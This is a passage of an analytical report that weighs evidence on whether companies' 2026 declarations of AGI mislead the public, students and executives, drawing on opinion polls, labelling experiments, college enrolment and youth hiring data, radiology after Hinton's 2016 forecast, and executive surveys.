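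Self-rated knowledge isn't rising either. In March 2026, 45% of US adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that only 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work, and that very few knew the related terms. Many respondents seemed to picture AI as a traditional computer, good at maths and bad at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues thought this was almost the opposite of the truth in 2024, though AI has since become extremely good at maths.

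The closest substitute for the missing survey on AGI is one about "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought about AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction and 7% mentioned images or videos. The same question about AGI would test Ng's view of the audience, which would be right if most people described a machine that could replace any office worker. If they described a good chatbot instead, the news that AGI had arrived would hardly change their plans.

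Asking people what they had in mind can change how we interpret a poll. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that half of 500 US adults surveyed in October 2025 agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Among people who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% among those who had also considered society.

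Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind determined their answers. That conclusion is too strong, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to think of its effects on society. But the follow-up question is good, and pollsters could easily ask it about AGI.

### When people expect AGI

Pollsters have more often asked when AGI will arrive. The research company Public First did so in several American polls, including those described in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) and in Public First's 2025 report of the same name. It also polled people in Britain. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza asked a random sample of Swedes a related question. The table gives the published reports' wording, which may differ slightly from that of the questionnaires.

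| Survey | Sample and date | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues | 2,052 US adults, March 2023 | A "human level" AGI | Expected between 2023 and 2029 on average, and 28% thought it already existed |
| Public First | British adults | A "human level" AGI | Expected between 2030 and 2039 on average |
| Dupont and colleagues | US adults, 2024 | AI reaching a human level of intelligence | 55% expected it by the end of the 2030s |
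| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedish adults, June to October 2024 | Computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% thought AI would lead to this |
| Public First | US adults, 2025 | AGI being built | Just over 21% expected it before the end of the decade |

The 2023 American poll poses a problem for Ng's view. More than a quarter of respondents thought human-level AGI already existed, three and a half years before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. GPT-4, released the same month as the poll, later scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' version of the human-level definition. Either these respondents had a much lower bar for AGI than Ng supposes, or they badly overestimated what AI could do.

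Other answers in the poll suggest that many people were judging AI by a general impression of its intelligence. Dupont and colleagues asked which animal the most advanced AI was closest to in intelligence, and 29% chose a human adult. Only 54% believed that AI could play chess at a human level, although a computer had beaten the world champion in the 1990s. Someone who judges AI this way could easily think AGI had arrived without having checked any list of abilities.

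In Britain, Public First found that 27% of respondents chose a human adult as the closest match for the intelligence of today's AI, almost the same share as in America. But on average, British respondents expected AGI about a decade later than Americans did. So people's forecasts do not depend only on how intelligent they think today's AI is.

The American figures are also hard to reconcile. In 2023, 28% of respondents thought AGI had already happened, but in 2025 only about 21% expected it by the end of the decade. Americans may have become more sceptical, perhaps because they had used chatbots and seen them fail, or different question wording may explain the drop. A figure for when the public expects AGI is therefore not much use without the exact question.

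The Swedish question set a very high bar. Fors Connolly and colleagues call it AGI, but they describe the question as covering "all types of jobs", which includes physical work as well as office work. Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would ever reach that level, and those who gave a date tended to put it more than 20 years away. The response rate was about 25%, so people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part.

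More of the Swedish respondents, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines able to do "all types of jobs". This seems inconsistent, since a superintelligence should be able to do any job. The answers could be consistent if respondents imagined a machine that outwits people but can't do physical work. Respondents may also have associated "superintelligent" with films while treating "all types of jobs" as a claim that needs proof.

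The survey is also relevant to the opposite worry, that a high bar for AGI makes people complacent. Among the Swedes, 40.9% expected AI to cause a major increase in unemployment, while 28.4% expected it to match people at every job. At least one in eight respondents therefore expected such an increase without AGI of this kind. These respondents don't see AGI as the point at which jobs first come under threat, though the survey can't show how many others do.

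Opinions about AGI can also be stable without being well informed. *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024) reports that Jason Jones and Steven Skiena asked Americans in 2021 and 2023 whether AGI should be built. Respondents were weakly in favour both times, with no statistically significant change, although ChatGPT came out in between. They may have had settled views, or may have given a mild answer to a question they had never thought about.

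### Experiments that change the name

The label "AGI" could raise people's expectations even if they have only a vague idea of what it means. Testing this requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about the same system under different names. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments, using older and more modest labels than AGI.

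In the first, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each rated one of ten terms without any description of the system. On a competence scale from 1 to 5, "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01, "algorithm" 3.74 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. The gap between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" is more than one standard deviation, which is large for a change of name. But "computer" scored higher than all three, at 4.23.

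The participants then compared the system with a person on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference to their ratings. On a five-point scale from "worse than a human" to "better than a human", the estimated gap between "artificial intelligence" and each of the other terms was at most 0.14 points. The margin of error was about 0.27 points either way, so Langer and colleagues could have missed a small effect but probably not a big one.

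Ng's argument depends more on how people compare AI with humans than on their general impression of AI. A student who avoids radiology needs to believe that AI will read X-rays better than a radiologist, not just that it is impressive. But Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare any machine with a human, they may lump all machines together as "not a human" and ignore the name. "AGI" might be an exception because, unlike "algorithm", it contains a claim about matching people.

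The second experiment had 622 participants and measured trust on a seven-point scale. When the system judged an employee's performance from recorded phone calls, trust averaged 2.48 if it was called "artificial intelligence" and 3.67 if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". When it assigned maintenance work in a factory, the averages were 4.94 and 4.60. A label that sounds more advanced can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on the job. An executive might likewise hold back from a project because it is described as "AGI".

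Langer and colleagues collected these answers before ChatGPT existed, when few participants could have tried a system like the ones they were rating. People can now compare a label with their own experience of AI. A search found no experiment that varied the label "AGI" itself, so the third link in Ng's argument lacks a direct test.

A more recent experiment tested another kind of inflated language, describing AI as if it were a person, which critics often say makes it sound more capable than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles to read between January and May 2026. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other groups read articles about recommendation systems, the software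 that suggests films or products, also in two versions.

Hou and colleagues asked the same kinds of questions before and after the reading, such as whether AI would be as good as doctors or teachers in 10 to 20 years. They kept 815 responses from people who passed a reading test. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures. The result was inconclusive for the other measure, whether AI would match teachers.

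A separate group of 97 people read alarming articles, including one warning that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power. They came to see AI's effect on society as clearly worse and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human work hardly changed. The data were about seven times as likely if there was no change in those views as under the alternative Hou and colleagues tested.

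In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reading a single text changed how people felt about AI but not what they expected it to do at work. This is some evidence against Ng's claim that students and executives change their expectations of AI's abilities. But the articles were about danger, not about AI having reached a milestone, and participants read them in one session, which is very different from seeing headlines for two years. Hou and colleagues do not rule out that repeated exposure has a larger effect.

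### Telling people that human-level AI is near

An experiment on timelines comes closer to Ng's worry. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes how the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the control group got no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts cited expert predictions that AI could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

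Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for measures such as a universal basic income. The survey took place in March 2024, so the 2026 group should have been by far the most worried if people took such forecasts at face value, but it was not. Reading any of the three texts raised concern about unemployment from technology, but only the group given the distant date of 2060 became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because that date seemed more believable, as UC Merced suggests. The participants also did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur.

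This suggests that people discount dramatic claims, which would protect them from exaggerated announcements of AGI but also lead them to discount accurate warnings. AI has advanced very quickly since March 2024, and a public that dismisses every short timeline would have dismissed the good forecasts too. The result should worry anyone who fears that a high bar for AGI hides AI's progress at least as much as it should reassure Ng.

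The experiment does not cover everything Ng describes, because its texts used the term "transformative AI", which is less familiar than AGI, and cited unnamed experts. A claim by the head of a famous company that AGI has already arrived, made about a product people can use, might be more persuasive than those texts, or less persuasive because listeners can see that the speaker has something to sell.

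Averages can hide a minority who respond strongly. If one reader in 50 gave up on a degree after hearing that AGI was near, an experiment with 600 people in each group would probably miss the effect, but across a country it would amount to a great many students. Surveys of students are a better way to find such people.

An inexpensive experiment that has not yet been run could test whether calling a model "AGI" changes what people expect of AI. Researchers could give everyone the same description of GPT-6 Astra, but call it "a new AI model" for a control group, "AGI" for a second group, and "AGI" with the speaker's definition for a third. If about 28% of the control group expected AI to match people at most jobs within five years, roughly 1,000 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a shift of six percentage points. If the AGI label raised expectations and adding the definition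 lowered them again, the increase would be due to leaving the term undefined.

### Wording moves experts too

Members of the public might give unstable answers because they know little about AI, but AI researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They randomly chose some respondents to be asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others to be asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

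The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but put the 50% date for every occupation 69 years later, in 2116.

These dates are very hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore have been the same or earlier. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

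The most likely explanation is that people think of a "task" as something short with a clear result, such as translating a page, and of an "occupation" as a whole job, such as surgeon or head teacher, with its responsibility, unusual situations and dealings with people. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers who got that version considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, which could have led them to give a later date.

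The survey's forecasts are now old, but it is still very good evidence of how much wording affects the answers. A year earlier, the same question about tasks had given a date of 2060. The forecast moved 13 years earlier over a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while changing the wording of the question moved it by 69 years. A journalist could cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect human-level AI by the middle of this century, or that they don't expect it until the next one.

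Specialists don't treat "every task" and "every occupation" as the same bar. This supports Ng's argument in one way, since it shows that small differences in definition can matter enormously. But it also weakens his suggestion that companies depart from one ordinary meaning of AGI, because ordinary listeners probably don't share a precise meaning either.

The public may pay less attention than researchers to the details of a definition. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes an American survey from before ChatGPT whose definition required machines to beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. In a pilot with a different sample, GovAI used the stricter definition from an earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, which required machines to beat workers at every task. The forecasts were similar. This is only weak evidence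 because the samples differed, but it suggests that many people react to the general idea of very capable AI and overlook the exact definition. If so, a company that states its lower bar openly could still mislead them.

Survey questions about AGI can also inadvertently measure whether people expect experts to agree. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the people it canvassed whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 45% called it likely while 49% called it unlikely. Someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that AGI already exists could reasonably answer "very unlikely" because they doubt that Marcus and other critics will ever accept it.

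Researchers could easily repeat the comparison of tasks with occupations on a newer panel that answers questions about AI every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an April and May 2026 survey of this panel, which includes scientists, economists, industry leaders and forecasters with good records. Giving each half of the panel a different definition would show whether the gap has narrowed now that AI can do many more tasks.

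### Why polls on fear of AI don't settle the question

Polls on whether people are worried about AI are far more common than polls on AGI, but they don't measure what people take AGI to mean. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Its 2,140 interviews took place between 24 and 28 September, about three weeks after Brockman and Huang made their claims about AGI, but the timing alone doesn't establish that those claims affected the result.

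The figure does not support this, because people's opinions on the pace of AI development don't show what they think AI can do, let alone where they got the idea. Someone can understand exactly what OpenAI means by AGI and still think AI is developing too fast. Someone who wrongly believes that Astra can do any job might be delighted and answer that the pace is about right.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also mentions other news, including company leaders' calls for a slowdown, President Trump's opposition to one, and political fights over data centres. Even a sharp rise since August would not show which of these had caused it.

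People often fear things that don't require AGI. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* summarises an experiment with more than 10,000 participants, who were more concerned about present problems such as job loss, bias and disinformation than about future threats to humanity. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was AI taking jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. A system that could only drive trucks could put him out of work without being AGI.

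## Enrolment data and student surveys on career choices

If AGI claims mislead students, as Ng believes, the harm could be serious, because a degree takes years and is hard to exchange for another. Many American students have changed subject because of AI, and computer science is losing students quickly. But the surveys were about AI, not AGI, and students have a more ordinary reason to avoid computing, since young people now find it harder to get jobs in it.

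### Why students change subject

The most useful survey is Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026). In October 2025 it asked 3,801 US students on two-year and four-year degree courses about AI and their choice of subject. Of these students, 16% said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. Among those on bachelor's degrees, 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to doing so, as had 56% of those on two-year associate degrees.

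Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) describes the question as one about AI's possible effect on the job market or on particular industries. A student who expects chatbots to take over routine programming could give the same answer as one who expects AI to match people at everything, but only the second believes that AGI is coming in the sense that worries Ng. The survey took place before Huang and Brockman declared AGI in 2026, so their declarations can't explain the 16%, though students could have heard earlier forecasts that AGI was a few years away.

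Gallup recruited its sample of students from an online panel that people choose to join, so it may not represent students in general. The sample also included only people already enrolled, so it left out the high-school students Ng was talking about and any school-leavers who decided against university because of AGI.

Axios reports that 70% of technology students had thought about changing, compared with 54% in business and the humanities and 52% in engineering. The figure for vocational students was 71%. That is odd if they fear AI that works through a computer, though vocational courses may include a lot of office and technical training.

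*A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 26% of those who switched because of AI went into the social sciences, 17% into business and 13% into technology. These are odd choices for students trying to avoid competition from human-level AI. Statistics Canada groups economists and accountants with software engineers, in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and where AI is unlikely to merely help the worker. The students may have misjudged which jobs are safe, or they may have been reacting to bad news about particular careers. AI seems to have attracted those who moved into technology.

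Other surveys also covered jobs in general terms. Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* describes one by the company Superhuman, in which 69% of US college students feared that AI would make it harder to find work. In the same survey, 22% had changed their major or concentration because of worries about the job market, though those worries may not have involved AI. Hakia's *Computer Science Enrollment Drops 15%* cites a survey by the careers platform Handshake in which 64% of pessimistic computer science students named generative AI as a factor in their pessimism.

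None of these surveys asked about AGI. A better questionnaire would ask students when they expect AI to do the job they are training for, where they got that idea, and how easily last year's graduates found work.

### The fall in computer science enrolment

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment records from American colleges, reported that enrolment in computer and information science fell at every level of study in autumn 2025. The table gives the changes from a year earlier.

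| Students | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, four-year institutions | Autumn 2025, preliminary | −7.7% |
| Computing, four-year institutions | 2025–26 academic year | −8.1% |
| Computing, undergraduates at four-year institutions | Spring 2026 | −8.4% |
| Computing, undergraduates at colleges that mainly award associate degrees but also some bachelor's degrees | Autumn 2025 | −3.6% |
| Computing, graduate students | Autumn 2025 | −14.0% |
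| All subjects and levels | Spring 2026 | +1.0% |

Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* notes that the 8.1% fall was steeper than in any other field. Some reports make the decline look more dramatic than it was. Fortune compares the 8.4% fall in spring with a 3.6% fall the previous autumn, which suggests that the decline more than doubled within months. But the National Student Clearinghouse gives the 3.6% figure for only one type of college, and the fall at four-year institutions was about 8% in both terms. The 15% in Hakia's headline refers only to graduate study, where visas may matter as much as AI because many graduate computing students in America come from abroad.

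The number of new students may also have fallen by more than the 8.4% drop in total enrolment, because the total includes students who chose their subject up to four years ago. If all four years had been the same size and only the number of first-years had changed, the new intake would have shrunk by about a third. The actual fall was probably smaller, because some older students switched too.

These records don't include students' reasons for their choices. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* makes this point about the preliminary figures, and mentions both layoffs at technology companies and fears about AI. Computer science enrolment had also grown for several years, so it had further to fall. It has slumped before, most famously after the dot-com crash of 2000, when few people were worried about AGI.

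Some students have moved to neighbouring subjects. Data science and data analytics had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and were growing at both undergraduate and graduate level. A student convinced that AI would soon do all intellectual work would have little reason to leave computer science for data science. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring Enrollment* (2026) also reports growth in health sciences. Students may be choosing these subjects because they think AI will be slow to replace nurses, or because hospitals are hiring.

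Data from the consultancy Encoura come closer to covering the high-school students Ng had in mind, because they track interest in a subject through the stages before enrolment. Encoura says computer science's fall from the top is accelerating and doubts that the decline is temporary. But falling interest is compatible with either explanation.

### Students who left university over AGI

A few students have given AGI as their reason for leaving university. Alice Blair left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* quotes her as fearing she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Her main concern was human extinction, so choosing a different degree would not have helped. She now writes for the Center for AI Safety. *No Fate But What We Make*, by the blogger elmerdata.ai, also describes Adam Kaufman,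 who left Harvard to work at Redwood Research on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI.

The blog calls this a "rare dropout wave" but names only two people. Blair and Kaufman attracted attention partly because their universities are famous, and there are surely other cases that no journalist has found. But even a few hundred more would not show up in national enrolment figures, because the United States had 18.6 million students in spring 2026.

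Neither case fits Ng's complaint well. Both students went to work on the dangers of advanced AI, and Blair at least seems to have had a very powerful system in mind. Even if her forecast is badly wrong, it doesn't follow that a company fooled her by calling a weaker system AGI.

In the same coverage, Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* quotes an argument closer to Ng's concern, that if AI will automate your career by 2030, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". The argument holds if the date is right and the degree has no other use. A student who accepts it because a company has announced AGI under a lower bar would be making the mistake Ng describes, but neither documented case shows this happening.

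### Radiology after Hinton's warning

Radiology is a cleaner test than computer science, because its job market stayed strong while forecasts about AI were bleak. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His forecast required only a system that was very good at reading medical images, not AGI.

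Some medical students took such warnings seriously. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong et al., 2019) surveyed 322 students. Only 29.3% agreed that AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 67.7% thought it would reduce demand for them. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI would stop them from considering it. Students who had spent a lot of time around radiology or felt they understood AI well tended to be less anxious.

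British students seemed even more discouraged. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit and colleagues, 2020) reported replies from 484 students at 19 medical schools, 49% of whom said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. This question was much looser than the one Gong and colleagues asked, because a student who had always wanted to be a surgeon could also answer yes. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and neither followed the students to find out which specialty they entered.

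Demand for radiologists stayed high, which did not fit the forecast well. A doctor who started American radiology training in 2016 would normally have finished around 2021, the earlier of Hinton's two dates, and would have had little trouble finding work. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Deena Mousa, 2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, and that average pay had reached $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 census put Britain's shortage of radiologists at 29%.

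Radiology did not run out of applicants either. Interest among American medical graduates had fallen in the years before Hinton's forecast, when new radiologists were struggling to find jobs, and it recovered as the job market did. In Britain, competition for radiology training posts increased, although it did in most other specialties too. The job market at the time therefore seems to have influenced applications more than the forecast did, regardless of what students said in surveys.

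Believing it may still have harmed individuals. A Canadian student who wanted to be a radiologist but became a less contented family doctor was worse off, even if another student took the training post. The effect on patients was probably smaller, because the number of radiologists each country produced was limited more by funded training posts than by applicants.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, having meant only image reading, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The precedent should give little reassurance to someone starting medical school now, because that student will not finish training as a radiologist until well into the 2030s and AI has improved enormously since 2016. Radiology does show that "AI will read scans better" and "hospitals will need fewer radiologists" are separate forecasts.

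### What experiments can add

Asking students why they changed subject is a poor way to find the cause, since people often have several reasons and may give the one in the news. A better method is to give randomly chosen students information about AI and record which course they take. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AGI, but two related ones are useful.

Wiswall and Zafar (2015), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, gave undergraduates at New York University accurate information about earnings in different fields, then asked again about their likely majors. Expected earnings affected their choices, but their tastes mattered more. If fear of AI influences students' choices partly by lowering the earnings they expect, many will stay in a subject they like even after hearing bad news about it.

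Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) studied workers instead, in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*. They told a randomly chosen group how automatable their occupation was. Those workers became more concerned about their future at work, and in highly automatable occupations the share willing to retrain rose by about five percentage points.

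This contrasts with Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which changing the forecast date for "transformative AI" hardly affected people's views. One plausible reason is that a figure about your own job is easier to act on than a date for a vague event. If that is right, an announcement that "AGI has arrived" might affect a student's plans less than a report that AI can now do most of a junior accountant's work. The two studies had different participants and questions, so this is only a guess, but a university could test it cheaply on applicants.

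### The job market students can see

Young people have good reason to worry about some careers, regardless of any claims about AGI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

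Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between these two results (an index of 89 is 19% below an index of 110), not a 19% fall in jobs. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

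Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Students would hear about this kind of change from friends a few years older.

It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's exposure to higher rates, and when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new results, reports that the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, well after rates had peaked.

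Other objections are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education levels of different occupations, and they do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. But education may be part of how AI causes the gap, since language models are better at the written, standardised knowledge that courses teach than at what people learn from years of practice. If so, controlling for education would hide part of the effect. That would also be rather discouraging for students, since much of what they are paying for is standardised knowledge.

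The French evidence on hiring is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and says that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. Ng's Turing-AGI Test covers those same work-from-home jobs.

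But the number of contracts ending in France also fell, and the Banque de France study found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. When fewer people leave, a firm needs fewer recruits to stay the same size. Young people lose out whether firms have fewer leavers to replace or use AI instead of replacing them, but these are different causes of lower hiring.

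The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from Canada, where youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in the jobs where AI seemed most able to replace people. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in the low-exposure jobs, a drop of about a sixth, and from 3.2% to 3% in the most replaceable jobs, a drop of about a sixteenth.

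The hiring rate in coding jobs also fell, from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points out that this rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, had earlier found that the number of coding professionals under 30 stagnated between November 2022 and December 2025, while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. That might reasonably put a young Canadian off programming, whatever the cause.

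The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people's chances of finding work had declined in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, but it measured the decline from 2019, long before ChatGPT was released. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth job market was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. AI can't be the main explanation for teenage unemployment, because few teenagers were competing for jobs such as software engineering.

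In Sweden, AI and a weaker economy both seem to be affecting the job market. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people were finding it harder to get jobs in fields affected by AI, while employment of older workers rose. But it attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to the weaker economy.

The disagreement matters to students because their course lasts several years. The job market could recover before they graduate if employers cut back on hiring because of interest rates or earlier over-hiring, but it will probably get worse if AI is doing the work that new graduates used to do.

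### Data that would separate belief from the job market

Timing is the easiest way to separate the effect of AGI claims from that of the job market. Most students who enrolled in autumn 2025 chose their course months earlier, so the fall in computer science enrolment that year came before Huang's and Brockman's declarations. Applications for entry in 2027 are more informative. If weekly applications to exposed subjects dropped suddenly after the first week of September 2026, while graduate hiring hardly changed, the AGI claims would be a plausible cause. A steady decline that tracked hiring with a delay of about a year would suggest that the job market was the cause.

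Comparing subjects would also help separate fear of AI from reactions to the job market. We would expect students who fear human-level AI to be wary of every career that consists of thinking and writing, even those where graduates currently do well, and students who follow the job market to avoid only the subjects where graduates are struggling. The most useful cases are careers with plentiful jobs but alarming forecasts, such as radiology after 2016, and careers with a weak job market but little exposure to AI.

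The best evidence would come from following the same people over time. Researchers could ask 17-year-olds what they think AGI means, when they expect AI to do the job they have in mind, and how easily they think recent graduates find work. They could then match the answers with enrolment records a year later. If beliefs about AI predicted enrolment choices among students with the same view of the current job market, Ng's account would look much stronger. Researchers would still need to find out whether those beliefs came from AGI claims or from using AI for homework.

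### A student choosing under two beliefs

The cost of a mistake depends on what the student gives up. In an invented example, an 18-year-old can take a job paying $35,000 a year or a four-year course that costs $10,000 a year and leads to a job paying $65,000. The example ignores tax, inflation, interest and the pleasure of learning. The course costs $180,000 altogether, including $140,000 in lost wages. The graduate then earns an extra $30,000 a year until AI takes over the graduate job, and has to take the $35,000 job instead.

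A student deciding whether to take a four-year course would go straight to work if they believed AI would be doing the graduate job by the time the course ended. They would take the course if they believed this was 20 years away, because they would then have 16 years of higher pay.

| Student's belief | AI actually does the job in 4 years | AI actually does the job in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years, so starts work now | Correct choice | Misses a net gain of $300,000 |
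| 20 years, so takes the course | Loses $180,000 | Correct choice |

With these figures, the course breaks even if the graduate job lasts until six years after graduation, which is ten years after the course starts. If only the two dates are possible, the student should enrol unless the chance of the earlier date is above 62.5%.

Suppose the true chance of the early date is 20%, but a company's AGI claim persuades the student that it is 70%. They skip a course that would have left them $204,000 better off on average. If instead the true chance is 70%, but the student hears that AGI is decades away and puts it at 20%, they take a course that loses them $36,000 on average. The first mistake is much more expensive here because the higher pay could last four times as long as the course. The loss from enrolling wrongly could be far greater for a longer or more expensive course, such as medicine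 in America.

What the student needs is a date for a particular job, and most AGI claims don't provide one.

Most of the losses in the table come from believing the wrong date for years, but a student can change their mind sooner. Someone who enrols and leaves after a year, on learning that AI will soon do the job, loses $45,000 instead of $180,000. Someone who starts work and enrols a year late loses $30,000 instead of $300,000 if the job still lasts until year 20.

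## Case reports and surveys of company executives

Ng's claim about executives is easier to test than his claim about students because it concerns plans for only a year or two. Many companies expected AI to change their workforce faster than it has. But there is little sign that AGI announcements caused this, and the average executive's forecast is so modest that it could prove too low.

### Expected job cuts and actual ones

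The consultancy McKinsey surveys companies about AI every year, so respondents' forecasts can be compared with later results. In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total workforce over the next year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that about eleven months later, only 14% said this had happened. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in who took part doesn't explain it.

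Respondents also overestimated growth, as 13% expected AI to increase their workforce but only 8% reported an increase. They have not become more cautious in predicting cuts, with 39% now expecting some in the coming year.

Executives can be wrong about jobs without being wrong about AI, so these results may be weaker evidence for Ng than they look. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI improved very quickly in those months. In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Executives may have judged the technology roughly right but overestimated how fast their own companies could reorganise around it. A pollster could test their judgment of the technology separately by asking which tasks AI will do unsupervised in a year's time, then checking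 the answers.

McKinsey's respondents also included middle managers and ordinary staff, and probably came from companies unusually keen on AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of the share of businesses using any AI in 2025 range from 18%, in a US Census Bureau survey that December, to McKinsey's 88%. For their own *Firm Data on AI*, they worked with central banks to survey a more representative sample of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

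More than 90% of these executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, and 63% expected no effect on jobs. Very few people who thought human-level AI was two years away would give these answers.

The averages hide some extreme views because the highest category for job cuts was "more than 5%", which Yotzov and colleagues counted as 7.5%. An executive who planned to replace half the staff therefore counted the same as one who planned to replace one in 13. About 8% of firms chose that category. If all of them expected a 30% cut, the average expected fall in employment would be about 2.5% instead of 0.7%, still far less than AGI would imply under a human-level definition.

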